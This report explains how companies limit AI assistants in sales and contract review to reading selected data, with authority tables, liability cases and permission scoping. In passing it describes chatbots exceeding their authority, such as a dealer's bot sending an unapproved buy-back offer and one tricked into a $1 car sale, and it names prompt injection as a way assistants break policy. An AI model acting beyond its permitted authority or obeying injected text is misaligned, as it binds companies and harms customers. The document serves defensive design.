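# Limiting AI assistants in sales and contract work to reading selected data: how it is done and where it fails

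## What these assistants do, and what it means to limit them

Sales and legal departments use AI assistants to get through more company data than their staff have time to read. An assistant here means an AI system that answers questions or produces analysis and drafts from company data, whether or not it can also act. A seller might ask it for an account's history before a call, and a lawyer might ask it to compare an incoming contract with the terms the company normally accepts. Many companies let the assistant read only the data a task needs, and only authorised staff can change records, approve terms and sign. This applies least privilege, an old rule of computer security that gives a user or program only the access its task requires. An assistant with no power to act cannot sign a bad contract, but it can still leak what it reads or influence the people who sign.

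### From open deal to signed contract

A company that sells to other businesses keeps its customers, contacts and deals in a database called a customer relationship management (CRM) system. The open deals make up the pipeline. Each has a value, an expected closing date and a stage, which marks how far the sale has progressed. HubSpot, a widely used CRM, has seven default stages, and its *Set up and manage object pipelines* gives the probability of winning a deal at each. The probability is 20% once the seller has an appointment, 40% once the customer qualifies as a buyer, 60% at "presentation scheduled", 80% at "decision maker bought-in" and 90% at "contract sent". The other two stages are for closed deals, at 100% for those won and 0% for those lost.

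The software multiplies the total amount in each stage by that stage's probability to get a weighted amount. Suppose a pipeline holds $500,000 of deals at "presentation scheduled" and $200,000 at "contract sent". The weighted amount is $300,000 plus $180,000, or $480,000. Sales managers base revenue forecasts on these figures, usually along with their own judgement about the larger deals. Moving a $100,000 deal from "presentation scheduled" to "decision maker bought-in" therefore adds $20,000 to the weighted amount, even if the customer has done nothing.

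The legal department gets involved around the time a contract goes out. The draft may be the seller's standard contract or one the customer insists on using. A reviewer compares the customer's terms with the playbook, the company's written rules on which contract terms it accepts, negotiates or refuses. For example, the company might accept payment within 30 days, allow 60 days as a fallback and refuse anything longer unless the finance director agrees. Where the draft departs from the playbook, the reviewer proposes a tracked edit, known as a redline, and the other side accepts it, rejects it or proposes another. Once the two sides agree, someone with the right to bind the company signs. An authority table lists who may approve or sign what, up to which value or risk.

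### Where an assistant enters

Sales teams usually start by using assistants to write summaries. OpenAI (2025) described an assistant for its own sales staff, who often spent an hour preparing for a thirty-minute call because the background was scattered across dozens of systems. The assistant writes daily meeting briefs and recaps from account history, call notes and activity in Salesforce, another CRM. It also answers product questions and links to the source documents. OpenAI reports a 20% productivity gain, which is a vendor's figure for its own technology.

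An assistant that summarises sales records can also make judgements from them. If call notes show that the customer's finance chief has agreed to the budget, the assistant can suggest moving the deal to the "decision maker bought-in" stage. It can also forecast, for instance by finding deals whose closing date has slipped several times and estimating how much of the quarter's pipeline will close.

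In The Law Society's *How solicitors are using AI tools for contract review*, Iain Murdoch, head of legal AI at the law firm Mills & Reeve, explains that a solicitor with a handful of documents might ask AI for a summary of each before reading them all in full. With hundreds or thousands, the solicitor might use a different tool that extracts key terms in bulk or flags contracts from another jurisdiction. On a large transaction, lawyers might once have read only a sample, perhaps 10% of the leases, to stay within the client's budget. They can now potentially review every one. Because generative AI is designed to create new text, Murdoch recommends other machine learning tools for strict data extraction.

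The next step is to compare the contract with a playbook. According to Anthropic's *Claude for legal teams*, its AI model Claude can mark each clause as standard, fallback, deviation or missing, and set the contract's wording beside the company's position. Under the payment rule above, a 60-day term would be a fallback and a 90-day term a deviation. An assistant can then draft the redline. *Microsoft Launches Copilot for Legal* (Ambrogi, 2026) reports that Copilot works out how the clause should change and Word enters the edit as an ordinary tracked change.

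By late 2026 AI assistants are common in both sales and legal departments, though most of the figures come from companies with something to sell. FTI Consulting's *AI Adoption in Corporate Legal Departments Doubles* (2026) put use at 87% of general counsel, the heads of companies' legal departments, up from 44% a year earlier. It also reported that 63% were using or trying generative AI to identify contract clauses, and 37% for first-pass review. These figures come from a survey of 224 general counsel in the summer of 2025, before the large AI companies began to build products for lawyers. Anthropic released its first legal plugin in February 2026, which LawSites judged relatively modest. On 12 May it released the much larger set described in Anthropic's *Claude for the legal industry*, with 12 plugins for particular kinds of legal work and more than 20 connectors, which link an assistant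 to other systems such as a CRM or a document store. Google Cloud (2026) released a preview of Gemini Enterprise for Legal on 25 August. OpenAI announced Astra for Law on 17 September, at first for selected US law firms, as Mint's *OpenAI launches Astra for Law in US* reported. Microsoft's Copilot for Legal went to Copilot customers worldwide on 15 October. In sales, Apollo, which sells AI software to sales teams, surveyed sales and marketing leaders for its *Only 6% of Go-to-Market Leaders Think AI Will Replace Their Teams* (2026). Of the respondents, 97% use AI, but only 17% describe theirs as fully operational and measured.

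### Five levels of power

These products differ a good deal in what they can do with the data once they have read it. Five levels cover the range.

| Level | In sales, the assistant... | In contract work, the assistant... |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Read | summarises an account's call notes before a meeting | lists the renewal dates in a folder of signed contracts |
| Suggest | proposes a new stage for a deal, and the seller decides | proposes a redline to a liability clause, and a lawyer accepts or rejects it |
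| Change a record | writes the new stage into the CRM | corrects a renewal date in the contract database |
| Approve | grants a discount that would otherwise need a sales manager's consent | clears a liability clause that the playbook refuses |
| Commit the company | sends the customer a quote at the discounted price | signs the contract |

A person can ignore a summary or a suggestion. A changed record is harder to ignore because colleagues and other programs treat it as fact. For example, a deal's new stage feeds directly into its weighted amount. When an assistant approves something, it removes a check that somebody put there on purpose. A commitment reaches the customer, and the company may be unable to withdraw it without the customer's agreement.

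A single product can span several levels. Anthropic announced a set of connectors for Claude in May. The one for Ironclad, a contract management system, lets Claude read stored contracts to answer questions about them. The one for Box, a file store, also lets Claude create and update content. The one for Docusign, an electronic signature service, covers agreement workflows from drafting through signature, and how close that comes to committing the company depends on who still has to sign. OpenAI's sales assistant moved to higher levels over time. It began with briefs and answers, and by September 2025 OpenAI was piloting versions that log CRM updates after calls and draft customer follow-ups to go out automatically.

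The underlying models are also now being designed to take actions. OpenAI designed GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, to work inside software instead of only recommending what a person should do next, and showed it formatting a legal contract in a demonstration video, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). OpenAI says the model can also update CRM records and fill in online forms, the technology site tbreak reported. A company that wants an assistant only to read has to set that limit itself, because it can no longer count on the technology being unable to do more.

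Strictly, a "read-only" assistant can retrieve data from a system but cannot create, change or delete anything in it. Only the reading level fits this definition. People often use the term for products that suggest changes as well, because nothing takes effect until a person agrees, but some of these products need write access. A suggested stage that appears in a chat window leaves the CRM unchanged, while a redline is stored in the contract file, so the software that adds it needs permission to write to that file. "Suggestion mode" is the more accurate name for a setting in which the assistant proposes a change and a person accepts or rejects it.

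Anthropic's own lawyers work in roughly this way. *Claude for the legal industry*, a company deployment guide with the same title as the May announcement, describes setting up Claude to comment in Google Docs with suggested edits and to recommend wording from Anthropic's commercial playbook. The protection depends on the setting and on the reviewer's attention. Microsoft's early users kept roughly seven in ten of the edits offered in suggestion mode.

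Product labels are a poor guide to what an assistant does. When Apollo asked respondents what "agentic AI" means, 30% chose autonomous agents that take actions across tools, 30% chose AI workflows with several steps, and 17% chose direct use of a language model, as in a chat. A buyer learns more by asking which of the five levels a product reaches, and in which system.

### Data, powers and decisions

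A company can limit which data the assistant sees, what it can do in connected systems, and who makes the decision. In conversation, people tend to call all three "access", so they may easily assume that one limit replaces another.

The limit on data determines what the assistant can read, such as the text of a contract but not the internal emails about it. Connectors query the system that holds the data directly, without an uploaded copy, and many apply the permissions of the person asking. Ironclad's connector returns only results that the user is allowed to see. Google Cloud promises to do the same for a law firm's ethical walls, the barriers that keep lawyers on one matter from seeing the files of another. The Indian Express' *OpenAI brings GPT-6 Astra to legal industry with tools for law firms* reported that OpenAI's legal integrations also keep existing permissions. Inherited permissions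 should prevent salespeople from using the assistant to open files they couldn't open themselves. But they do little to limit the assistant to the data a task requires, since most employees can open far more than that.

What the assistant can do depends on the account it connects through. This may be the user's own account or a service account, which belongs to a program and has its own permissions. If the account cannot edit deals, no instruction will let the assistant edit one through it.

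A rule about who decides applies to people, and it can be combined with almost any set of technical permissions. Anthropic explains in the guide that lawyers review and approve the output of its legal plugins before it is used. The plugins run in Claude Cowork, a desktop application that can read and write local documents and work for minutes or hours on one task, and the lawyer reviews the result at the end. The lawyer still makes the decision, but the software has fairly wide permissions until then. Other rules are only advice, which a lawyer in a hurry can skip. Mint reported that OpenAI advises lawyers to check Astra for Law's answers and sources before relying on them. The check is worth making because the product answered 54% of 200 legal research questions correctly in OpenAI's own evaluation.

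Any of these limits can hold while another fails. An assistant that sees only one seller's deals can still spoil the forecast for those deals if it can edit them. An assistant that reads every customer contract but cannot write to any system may still put one customer's discount into a brief about another. A company's policy may reserve discounts for the sales manager while the assistant's service account has permission to edit the discount field. The assistant can then break the policy by mistake or because of a prompt injection, which is text placed in the material it reads that it treats as an instruction. Even when the permissions are correct, a tired reviewer who accepts every redline is letting the assistant decide. Psychologists call this tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking automation bias.

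### An example company

A hypothetical company has 40 sellers and 1,200 open deals, or 30 per seller. Its legal department receives 300 contracts a month from customers, and 60 of them contain a term outside the playbook.

Assistants are appealing because they could save staff many hours of work. A sales manager who spent five minutes on the notes for each deal would need 100 hours to go through the pipeline once. In Ambrogi's account, a Microsoft lawyer says that a contract review that might take an hour can often take several minutes with Copilot. At an hour each, 300 reviews a month would occupy about two full-time lawyers. IT-Online's *Sales leaders risk AI agent sprawl* (2026) reports that the research firm Gartner expects AI agents, assistants that carry out tasks for themselves, to outnumber sellers ten to one by 2028, but expects fewer than 40% of sellers to say that agents have improved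 productivity. At this company, that ratio would mean 400 agents, and somebody would have to set the permissions for each one.

Suppose the company starts cautiously. The assistant reads the pipeline and suggests stages, and it compares each contract with the playbook and drafts redlines. Sellers change the stages themselves. Lawyers and managers decide on the 60 contracts with unusual terms, about three each working day, and an authorised person signs every contract. The assistant still has some influence over what those people look at. If it marks an unusual clause as standard, the contract is grouped with the other 240, which a busy lawyer has the least reason to read closely.

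## Deciding which decisions stay with authorised staff, and why

Companies usually give four reasons for keeping approval with people: a tool that can act may bind the company, lawyers have professional duties, staff shouldn't approve their own requests, and someone has to be accountable for the result. But human approval takes staff time. Most of the example company's contracts stay within the playbook, and a lawyer who reads those in full is mostly confirming that nothing is wrong.

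### The power to bind the company

A company makes contracts through people it has authorised. A sales manager who may grant discounts of up to 20% binds the company when she agrees to 15%. She may also bind it at 25% if the company has led the customer to believe she can agree to that. Lawyers call this apparent authority. It depends on what the company shows outsiders, so an authority table the customer has never seen offers little protection. *The Bot Gave Away the Store* applies the idea to customer-service chatbots. A chatbot carries the company's brand and has an official role, so a customer has no obvious reason to check its answers.

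The main US law on contracts made by software is the National Conference of Commissioners on Uniform State Laws' *Uniform Electronic Transactions Act* (1999), a model law that every state except New York has adopted, according to Proskauer's *Contract Law in the Age of Agentic AI*. It defines an electronic agent as a program that someone uses to start an action or respond to electronic records without review by an individual. Section 14 covers the contracts these programs make. Under Minnesota's version, in Minnesota Statutes' *Automated Transactions*, two electronic agents can form a contract even if no individual knew what they did or reviewed the terms. An electronic agent can also form a contract with a person, such as a customer who clicks to accept a quote.

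The official comments treat the program as a tool and hold its user responsible for the results. If a company's computer issues a purchase order when stock runs low, the order is the company's, just as if an employee had typed it. The commissioners were writing about software that follows preset instructions. They expected that AI might one day act autonomously, and left courts to interpret the definition to fit. On the plain wording, a seller who reads an assistant's draft quote and sends it has made the offer herself, while an assistant that sends a quote no one has read is acting as an electronic agent.

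The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act protects customers from their own errors more than it protects companies from theirs. A customer who types 1,000 instead of 100 into a seller's ordering system can withdraw if the system gave no chance to correct the error, provided the customer reports it promptly, returns the goods and has had no benefit from them. When the seller's own program makes the error, the seller generally has to rely on the ordinary law of mistake, which helps most when the other side had reason to know of the error. Nobody could seriously expect to buy a large SUV for $1, a price that a user once tricked a Chevrolet dealer's chatbot into accepting. But a customer could easily believe a 25% discount was intended when the company meant 15%, so the law is less likely to help the seller in that case.

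An AI assistant can cost its owner money even if it has no authority to sign contracts. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a case before British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, a passenger had asked the airline's website chatbot about reduced fares after a death in the family. The chatbot told him he could apply within 90 days of the ticket's issue, even if he had already travelled, but the airline's policy didn't allow applications after travel. Air Canada argued that it was not liable for the chatbot's answer. The tribunal found that the airline was responsible for its website, including the chatbot, and awarded the passenger C$650.88 in damages, or C$812.02 with interest and fees.

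Rivers based the decision on negligent misrepresentation, a failure to take reasonable care that information is accurate. He did not find that the chatbot had made a contract, and a small-claims tribunal does not set binding precedent. But this chatbot had only answered a question, the lowest of the five levels of power. A wrong answer to a seller is an internal error that a colleague may catch, but the same answer to a customer can be a statement by the company.

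Later rulings point mostly the same way. DLA Piper's *The emerging common law of chatbots* (2026) describes a decision by the Higher Regional Court of Hamm in Germany, which held a medical practice liable for its chatbot's misstatements to consumers and rejected the defence that the chatbot was a third party. PYMNTS's *Ninth Circuit Rules AI Agents Act on Behalf of Users, Not Developers* (2026) reports a September 2026 ruling by a US federal appeals court that the person who directs an AI agent to enter a password-protected website is the one responsible for the access. That case concerned website access, so it settles little about contracts.

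A Chinese court reached the opposite conclusion in January 2026. A user had caught an AI system making up a university campus, and the system generated a promise to compensate him if it turned out to be wrong. The law firm Gowling WLG put the amount at 100,000 yuan. The Hangzhou Internet Court dismissed his claim. It held that an AI cannot make a binding declaration of its own, and that the developer had not authorised this one to speak for the company, Sixth Tone reported. A company that sets up an assistant to quote prices to its customers would find it much harder to argue that it had not authorised the assistant to speak for it.

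Disputes like this can also end without going to court. Jalopnik's *AI Chatbot Makes Reasonable Buy-Back Offer, Dealer Revokes It* describes a Toronto BMW dealer whose chatbot, "Quinn", texted a customer an offer of $27,162.79 for his car. A salesperson then withdrew it and offered $20,000, but the dealer honoured the first figure after the broadcaster CBC got in touch. The dealer's sales manager said that Quinn was only supposed to relay offers made by staff, and that an employee's miscommunication had led it to treat the customer's loan balance as an offer. From now on, only human employees will present such offers.

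Nothing in this law requires a person to approve a contract, and Section 14 was written so that companies could do without that approval. But the law still holds the company to the result, so this reason for human approval is stronger when a commitment is larger and harder to undo. It justifies keeping an assistant from promising unlimited liability, but it is a poor reason to have a lawyer read every standard order.

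### Lawyers' professional duties

A lawyer who uses an AI assistant still has a lawyer's duties. The American Bar Association's Formal Opinion 512, issued in 2024, applies its model rules of conduct to generative AI. Lawyers must have a reasonable understanding of what a tool can and cannot do, and must check its output as far as the tool and the task require. The opinion also covers confidentiality and the supervision of work done with AI. It is advisory, since each state sets the rules for its own lawyers. *When AI output tips to bad but nobody notices* (Restrepo, Restrepo and colleagues, 2026) lists similar guidance from Texas, California, Michigan and North Carolina.

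New York has a newer rule, in force since 1 June 2026, for documents filed in court. Judges may adopt a model version under which anyone who uses AI must carefully review the filing and make sure that it contains no invented cases or statutes. The signature certifies that the review took place. The rule doesn't apply to sales contracts, but like Opinion 512, it allows people to use AI as long as they check the output and take responsibility for it.

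Williams (2026) points out in *From Process to Evidence* that Opinion 512 lets a lawyer check results less when earlier testing gives a reasonable basis for relying on them. Routine contracts could therefore get very light review, if somebody has done the testing. But Williams argues that the evidence to justify such reliance mostly doesn't exist. Studies measure how often particular tools fail, but not how serious the failures are or how likely a reviewer is to notice them. The New York State Bar Association acknowledged that independent benchmarks were unavailable, but still told lawyers in its guidelines to vet tools for reliability.

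Williams also separates errors of commission from errors of omission. A lawyer can catch an invented citation by looking it up, but can find a missing point only by doing the work again. If an assistant reviewing a contract lists ten departures from the playbook and misses an eleventh, a lawyer who reads only the list cannot tell that anything is missing, and may wrongly believe she has reviewed the contract itself.

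These duties apply to lawyers, so they only partly explain why some decisions stay with authorised staff. A sales manager who agrees a price has no duty under Opinion 512, and companies routinely let business staff sign standard contracts that no lawyer has read. The duties cover how a lawyer handles a contract she receives, but the company still has to decide which contracts to send her.

### Separation of duties and officers' certification

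Separation of duties is an old accounting control that divides a transaction so that nobody can both request something and approve it. A seller on commission gains from any discount that closes the deal, so a sales manager decides whether to grant it. The split guards against fraud and catches honest mistakes, provided the second person checks the request independently.

The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 gives senior officers of companies that report to the US securities regulator a personal interest in such controls. Under section 302, the chief executive and chief financial officer must certify for each annual and quarterly report that they have reviewed it, that to their knowledge it contains no materially untrue statement, and that they are responsible for the company's internal controls and have evaluated them. Under section 906, an officer who knowingly certifies a false report faces a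 fine of up to $1 million and up to ten years in prison, or up to $5 million and twenty years if the false certification is wilful.

If a seller promises even one customer the right to return the goods, the company may have to delay recording the revenue from that sale, so the finance department needs to know. But the Act does not require a person to approve each deal. Officers certify a system of controls, some of which are automatic. Quoting software that refuses any discount above 10% without a manager's consent applies the same rule every time, and an auditor can test it. A language model is harder to certify because it may treat two nearly identical requests differently. Figures that feed into financial reports need additional, separate checks.

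Separation of duties requires independence, and an assistant can remove it without anyone noticing. Suppose a seller asks the assistant to write the case for a 15% discount, and the same assistant then decides whether to approve the discount. The process still has two steps, but one system both wrote the argument and judged it. Using a second model from another company to judge the request would help a little, but it would still be working from the seller's call notes.

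### Someone who can answer for the decision

When a contract goes wrong, the company needs a person who can explain why it agreed to the terms, and whom it can overrule, retrain or dismiss. The law does not hold the machine responsible. The comments to the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act explain that its attribution rule keeps people from ascribing a record to a machine instead of to whoever operates or programs it. Restrepo and colleagues similarly conclude that the lawyer who signs a court filing is responsible for it, whichever tool wrote the draft.

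But a person can answer for a decision without making it. Sales directors answer for discounts that their managers grant while the directors are on holiday. A director could also answer for a rule that lets software grant small discounts, as long as she chose the rule, sees the results and can switch it off. A lawyer who accepts forty redlines in a morning is formally answerable for them but may be unable to explain any of them. The New York State Bar Association's AI committee has questioned whether supervision without understanding can work. Accountability therefore requires a named owner with real control, and a signature on every document is only one way to get that.

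### The case for automatic approval

Companies already make many contracts that nobody reads. In an example from the comments to the 1999 Act, a carmaker's computer orders parts and the supplier's computer confirms the order because it falls within preset limits. A company can similarly set up contract management software to send its own confidentiality agreement for signature without legal review, as long as nobody has changed the text. A lawyer approved that wording when the company adopted the form, so reading it again for each customer delays the sale without protecting anyone.

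Regulators have started to accept automated legal work too. In May 2025 the UK's Solicitors Regulation Authority approved Garfield AI, the first law firm based on AI, which prepares claims for debts of up to £10,000 and charges £2 for a letter before legal action. SUD.UA's *AI Wins a Court Case for the First Time*, citing The Telegraph, reports that a freelancer won a £7,000 dispute with documents the system had prepared, although a barrister represented her at the hearing. Insurance can also cover some of the financial risk. Lloyd's of London began to insure against losses from AI errors in May 2025, according to PYMNTS's *Courts to Companies* (2026).

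The strongest argument against keeping decisions with staff is that the human reviewer may be worse at making them. In September 2025 LawNext reported on a study by the research group LegalBenchmarks.ai, which gave 30 real contract-drafting tasks to 13 AI tools and to in-house commercial lawyers with an average of ten years' experience. The lawyers produced a reliable first draft 56.7% of the time, and the AI tools averaged 57%. The best tool, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, reached 73.3%, against 70% for the best lawyer. In tasks with high legal risk, specialised legal tools gave explicit warnings in 83% of their drafts and general tools in 55%, while the lawyers gave none. One lawyer also wrote a 9% penalty where the instructions said 10%, a mistake that no AI tool made.

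The lead at the top is small, since each of the 30 tasks counts for 3.3 percentage points. If each tool attempted every task, only 60 of the 450 drafts came from people. The lawyers were better at working out what the client wanted and at avoiding needless concessions. Only a lawyer managed to copy a company's full details from a screenshot. These were also drafting tasks, and a 73.3% reliability rate would be alarming in a system that approved contracts by itself.

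A larger comparison, *Law Professors Prefer AI Over Peer Answers* (Salinas, Frieders and colleagues, 2026), had sixteen contract law professors from fourteen US law schools and two AI systems write short answers to the same questions that students might ask. In 2,918 blind comparisons, the professors chose which of two answers they would rather give a student. They preferred AI answers to professors' answers about 75% of the time. All sixteen preferred the AI overall, and its lead held for hypothetical cases, which require applying the law to new facts. The professors flagged 3.5% of AI answers as likely to harm a student's learning, compared with 12.1% of professors' answers.

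The conditions favoured the AI to some extent. Salinas and colleagues asked the professors to spend no more than about three minutes on each answer and to do no research. The answers ran to roughly 90 words, and the judges chose which they preferred instead of marking them right or wrong. Explaining contract law to a first-year student also differs greatly from noticing that a definition on page 3 undoes the liability cap on page 40. Giving an assistant reference material, such as a playbook, doesn't guarantee better answers. NotebookLM, which had the course textbook to draw on, lost more often than it won against the plain Gemini model, even on questions that the textbook answered.

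Both studies tested models from 2025, and newer ones are considerably stronger. When Salinas and colleagues used another AI model as the judge, Claude Opus 4.7 ranked first and every AI system outranked the professors. It would be unwise to design an approval process that assumes lawyers read better, because the assistant may well already be the better reader of routine contracts.

### Which reasons survive a better reader

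Suppose a lawyer's review costs $100 and lowers the chance of a serious mistake by half a percentage point. The review is worth the money if such a mistake would cost more than $20,000, because 0.5% of $20,000 is $100. If the assistant improves, so that review lowers the chance by only a tenth of a point, the threshold rises to $100,000. It rises further if reviewers tend to miss the assistant's errors. As the assistant improves, lawyers can therefore stop reviewing small contracts first and keep reviewing those where a mistake could do serious damage.

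That calculation treats mistakes as independent, which they may not be. If a law firm gives forty of its clients the same cleverly worded liability clause, an assistant that misreads it once may misread it forty times. A team of lawyers would probably disagree about the clause at some point and discuss it. So a company that allows automatic approval should limit its total exposure from automatically approved contracts, as well as the size of each one.

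Separation of duties is still needed however accurately an assistant reads, because it should not approve a discount based on notes written by the seller who wants it. Someone must also remain accountable, though this can be whoever owns the rule instead of a person assigned to each contract. The professional duty to check becomes lighter as evidence from testing builds up, and Opinion 512 allows for that.

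Another reason to leave exceptions to authorised staff, which companies seldom list, is that an assistant that sees only selected data will often lack the facts that justify them. The sales director may know that a customer is about to open ten new offices, or that the company wants to leave that market, and these facts may not appear in the contract or the CRM. The director may therefore make a better decision than the assistant, even if the assistant is better at reading the documents. The company could give the assistant more data, but that would undo some of the protection it wanted.

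### An authority table for the example company

The example company can now set out in a table who decides on discounts, confidentiality agreements and liability caps, which limit how much the company must pay if something goes wrong. The figures are illustrative, and another company would choose its own.

| Decision | What the assistant may do | Who approves | What would justify automatic approval |
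| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Discount up to 10% and $10,000 | Find discounts on similar deals and draft the quote | Seller | Justified now, if quoting software enforces both limits |
| Discount above either limit, up to 20% and $50,000 | Summarise the request and suggest a counter-offer | Sales manager | A fixed rule for a narrow group, such as small renewals, where managers almost always agree |
| Any larger discount | Calculate the effect on revenue | Finance director | Nothing foreseeable: such cases are rare, costly and often turn on facts outside the data |
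| Liability cap of up to 12 months' fees | Compare the clause with the playbook | Lawyer | A low rate of missed departures in a blind test, plus a ceiling on contract value |
| Liability cap above 12 and up to 24 months' fees | Mark it as a fallback and draft a redline | Senior lawyer | The same test, for small contracts only, with a limit on total exposure |
| Higher cap, or no cap | Flag it and gather the related clauses | General counsel and finance director | Nothing foreseeable: the loss could far exceed the value of the deal |
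| Company's own confidentiality agreement, unchanged | Fill in names and dates | Head of legal, once, for the form itself | Justified now, if software confirms that the rest of the text is identical |
| Customer's confidentiality agreement | Compare it with the playbook and draft redlines | Lawyer | A blind test with no serious misses, and a lawyer for any unusual term |

The two rows that are ready for automatic approval don't depend on the assistant's judgement, because ordinary software can check a percentage or compare two texts the same way each time. The company can begin with these rows while it collects evidence on the harder ones. An authorised person still signs every contract, but for an unchanged confidentiality agreement she only has to check the names and dates.

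For the blind test, lawyers read contracts in full without seeing the assistant's results, then compare their findings with the assistant's. This deals with Williams's point about omissions, because the lawyers look for departures in the contract itself. Williams also warns that judging one piece of generated text is little help in judging the next. But checking against a playbook is easier to measure, since the playbook holds a fixed list of positions and the assistant either finds each departure or misses it. If the assistant misses nothing in 300 representative contracts that contain departures, the company can be about 95% confident that it misses departures in fewer than 1% of such contracts. The company would have to repeat the test whenever the model or the playbook changed.

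A seller could also get around the limits in the table by splitting a $20,000 discount into two quotes of $10,000 and approving both. The company therefore adds up all discounts to the same customer over twelve months. Because of what happened at Air Canada and the Toronto dealer, it also requires that when the assistant drafts a message containing a price or a promise, the person with authority over that row of the table sends it.

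Suppose a customer who would pay $100,000 a year asks for a 15% discount, a liability cap of 24 months' fees and the use of its own confidentiality agreement. The sales manager decides on the discount, which would reduce annual fees to $85,000. The cap would then be $170,000 instead of the standard $85,000, and a senior lawyer has to decide on that. Another lawyer reviews the confidentiality agreement. Each of them might reasonably approve one concession without anyone noticing that the customer is getting all three. The assistant can help by showing every approver the full list of requests. The sales manager, who is responsible for the deal, decides whether the company still wants it on those terms.

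## Choosing the data the assistant can see

The authority table keeps decisions with people, but those people will often rely on what the assistant tells them, which depends on what it has read. A company can choose the assistant's data in this order: write down the task, list the records and fields it needs, choose whose permissions apply, set the limit in the system that holds the data, and test the limit by asking for something out of scope. Connecting a CRM may take only a few clicks, but a company that does so before writing down the task cannot tell whether a limit is too loose or too tight.

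### From a task to a list of fields

A specific task such as "Suggest a stage for each open deal, using call notes from the last 90 days" rules out closed deals, older notes and the legal department's files, while "Help the sales team" is too vague to rule anything out. The example company starts with the deal-stage task and with comparing customers' contracts against the playbook. Its sales managers also want a forecast for the quarter.

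| Task | What the assistant reads | What stays out |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Suggest a stage for a deal | Stage, amount, closing date, contacts' job titles, call notes from the last 90 days | Other sellers' deals, contacts' phone numbers, commission |
| Forecast the quarter | Stage, amount, closing date and past changes to each, for all 1,200 open deals | Call notes, contacts |
| Compare a contract with the playbook | The draft, the playbook, earlier agreements with that customer and their amendments, annual fees from the CRM | Other customers' contracts, legal advice, the rest of the CRM |

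The forecast needs data on every deal but almost no text, while the stage suggestions need a lot of text about a few deals. A single assistant given the data for both tasks could read the call notes for all 1,200 deals, which neither task requires.

The best way to make the list is to do the task by hand a few times and write down everything that gets opened. The contract task, for example, needs annual fees because the authority table gives liability caps in months of fees. A lawyer who wrote the list from memory could easily leave them out.

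Free text is hard to limit. A CRM can hide the commission field, but it can only show or hide a call note as a whole. Sellers use these notes to record things as varied as a contact's illness, a rival's price and sometimes a password. Where the task allows it, the company can give the assistant a number instead of the text. For example, a forecast might use the number of open complaints from a customer rather than the complaints themselves.

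### Whose permissions apply

The assistant can use the access of the person asking, run under its own service account, or get access for one task only.

The first arrangement, inherited permissions, is the usual one for Claude. In legal document systems, it applies to individual matters (single cases or transactions a lawyer handles for a client) and folders, according to Anthropic's deployment guide. The company does not have to write new permissions, and when an employee changes jobs, the assistant's access changes along with the employee's.

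Letting the assistant inherit each user's permissions works badly when users can already see too much. Suppose somebody put a spreadsheet of salaries on the shared drive and forgot to restrict it. Nobody has found it because nobody had a reason to look in that folder, but an assistant that searches the whole drive for a name may find it in seconds. Similarly, if all 40 sellers can open all 1,200 deals, the assistant can read all 1,200 for any of them, though each seller works on only about 30. The company would have to correct its users' permissions first, and on an old shared drive that could take much longer than installing the assistant.

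A service account suits work that has no single user, such as a forecast that runs overnight. The administrator can give it access to exactly the fields in the table, and the logs record the program's reading separately from the staff's. But everyone who can question the assistant gets answers from the same data, even if they don't have permission to open that data themselves.

*Copilot Agent with Salesforce* (GBDEV2210, 2025), a post on Microsoft's user forum, describes an assistant built with Microsoft's Copilot Studio. The developer connected it to a Salesforce test system through a service account with administrator privileges, and any user of the assistant could then retrieve all the Salesforce data. The developer noticed this before using the assistant on live records. An administrator account is tempting because it avoids permission errors, so the first demonstration goes well.

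Limiting the account to the necessary fields helps, but the company also has to limit who can query the assistant. An account that reads all 1,200 deals is fine for a forecast that only sales managers can query. If sellers can query it too, each of them can learn about the 1,170 deals that aren't theirs. Some products, such as Salesforce's background agent, are designed to read more than their users may see.

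### Access for one task only

The third arrangement comes closest to least privilege, because the assistant gets access only to the data its current task needs and loses it when the task ends. The difficulty is knowing in advance which data the task will need.

Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues (2025), in *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing*, explain why permissions are harder to set for AI agents than for ordinary software. A phone app does a fixed set of things, so its developer can list the permissions once, and anyone can check the list against the code. An agent is given its task in a sentence, and the permissions it needs depend on that task. If a programmer asks an agent to comment on issue 745 that the work is done, it needs to open that issue and write in the comment box, and it should be able to reach nothing else. If she then asks it to summarise the issue,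 its permissions should change again. The system could restart the agent with new permissions, but the agent would lose what it had learned. If the agent keeps its context, the system has to work out the new permissions while that context still contains text from outsiders.

In *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents*, Noyan (2026) tested role and task limits on 100 tasks at an invented company. Role limits removed about 28% of risk-weighted access. Adding task limits raised the reduction to about 84%, but just over a fifth of tasks then lacked a permission they needed.

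When an assistant lacks a permission it needs, it either fails the task or stops to ask someone for access. If one in five of the example company's contract reviews stopped like this, staff would get 60 requests a month, on top of the 60 contracts that already need a decision. People who get that many requests may start to approve them without looking, and then the limit protects very little. Christodorescu and colleagues describe the same trade-off in general terms, between wider access, which makes an agent better at its task, and the narrower access that least privilege calls for.

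The example company can avoid most of the guesswork because its tasks repeat. Each contract review needs much the same kinds of document, so a lawyer can write the list once and the system only has to fill in the customer's name. In that respect, the assistant is more like the phone app than a general-purpose agent.

The company uses all three arrangements. Stage suggestions run with the seller's permissions, which an administrator has first narrowed to the seller's deals. The forecast runs under a service account that only sales managers can query. For a contract review, the assistant has access to one customer's contract folder only while the lawyer has the review open.

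### Setting the limit in the source system

A permission set in the CRM protects data better than an instruction to the assistant such as "use only the deals of the seller who is asking", although the instruction is easier to write. The permission applies the same way however someone words the request. Christodorescu and colleagues explain that a model that correctly refuses improper access 99% of the time still fails 1% of the time, which an attacker can exploit, and that nobody can prove a language model will always follow a rule. A prompt injection might also tell the model to ignore the rule.

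In Salesforce, an administrator can limit which kinds of record an account can read, which fields it can read in them, and which individual records it can read. The safest approach is to make records private by default and then open only the ones the task needs. The automated routines that assistants often use to fetch data also need checking. An administrator can set a routine to run with the system's permissions instead of the user's, and it can then return records the user could never open.

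A company that connects several systems to an assistant also needs to know which of them a given task can reach. Claude for Legal, Anthropic's set of tools for lawyers, comes with a list of connectors, but in May 2026 the security firm PromptArmor warned in *Claude for Legal Risk* that Claude can also use any other connector the organisation has enabled.

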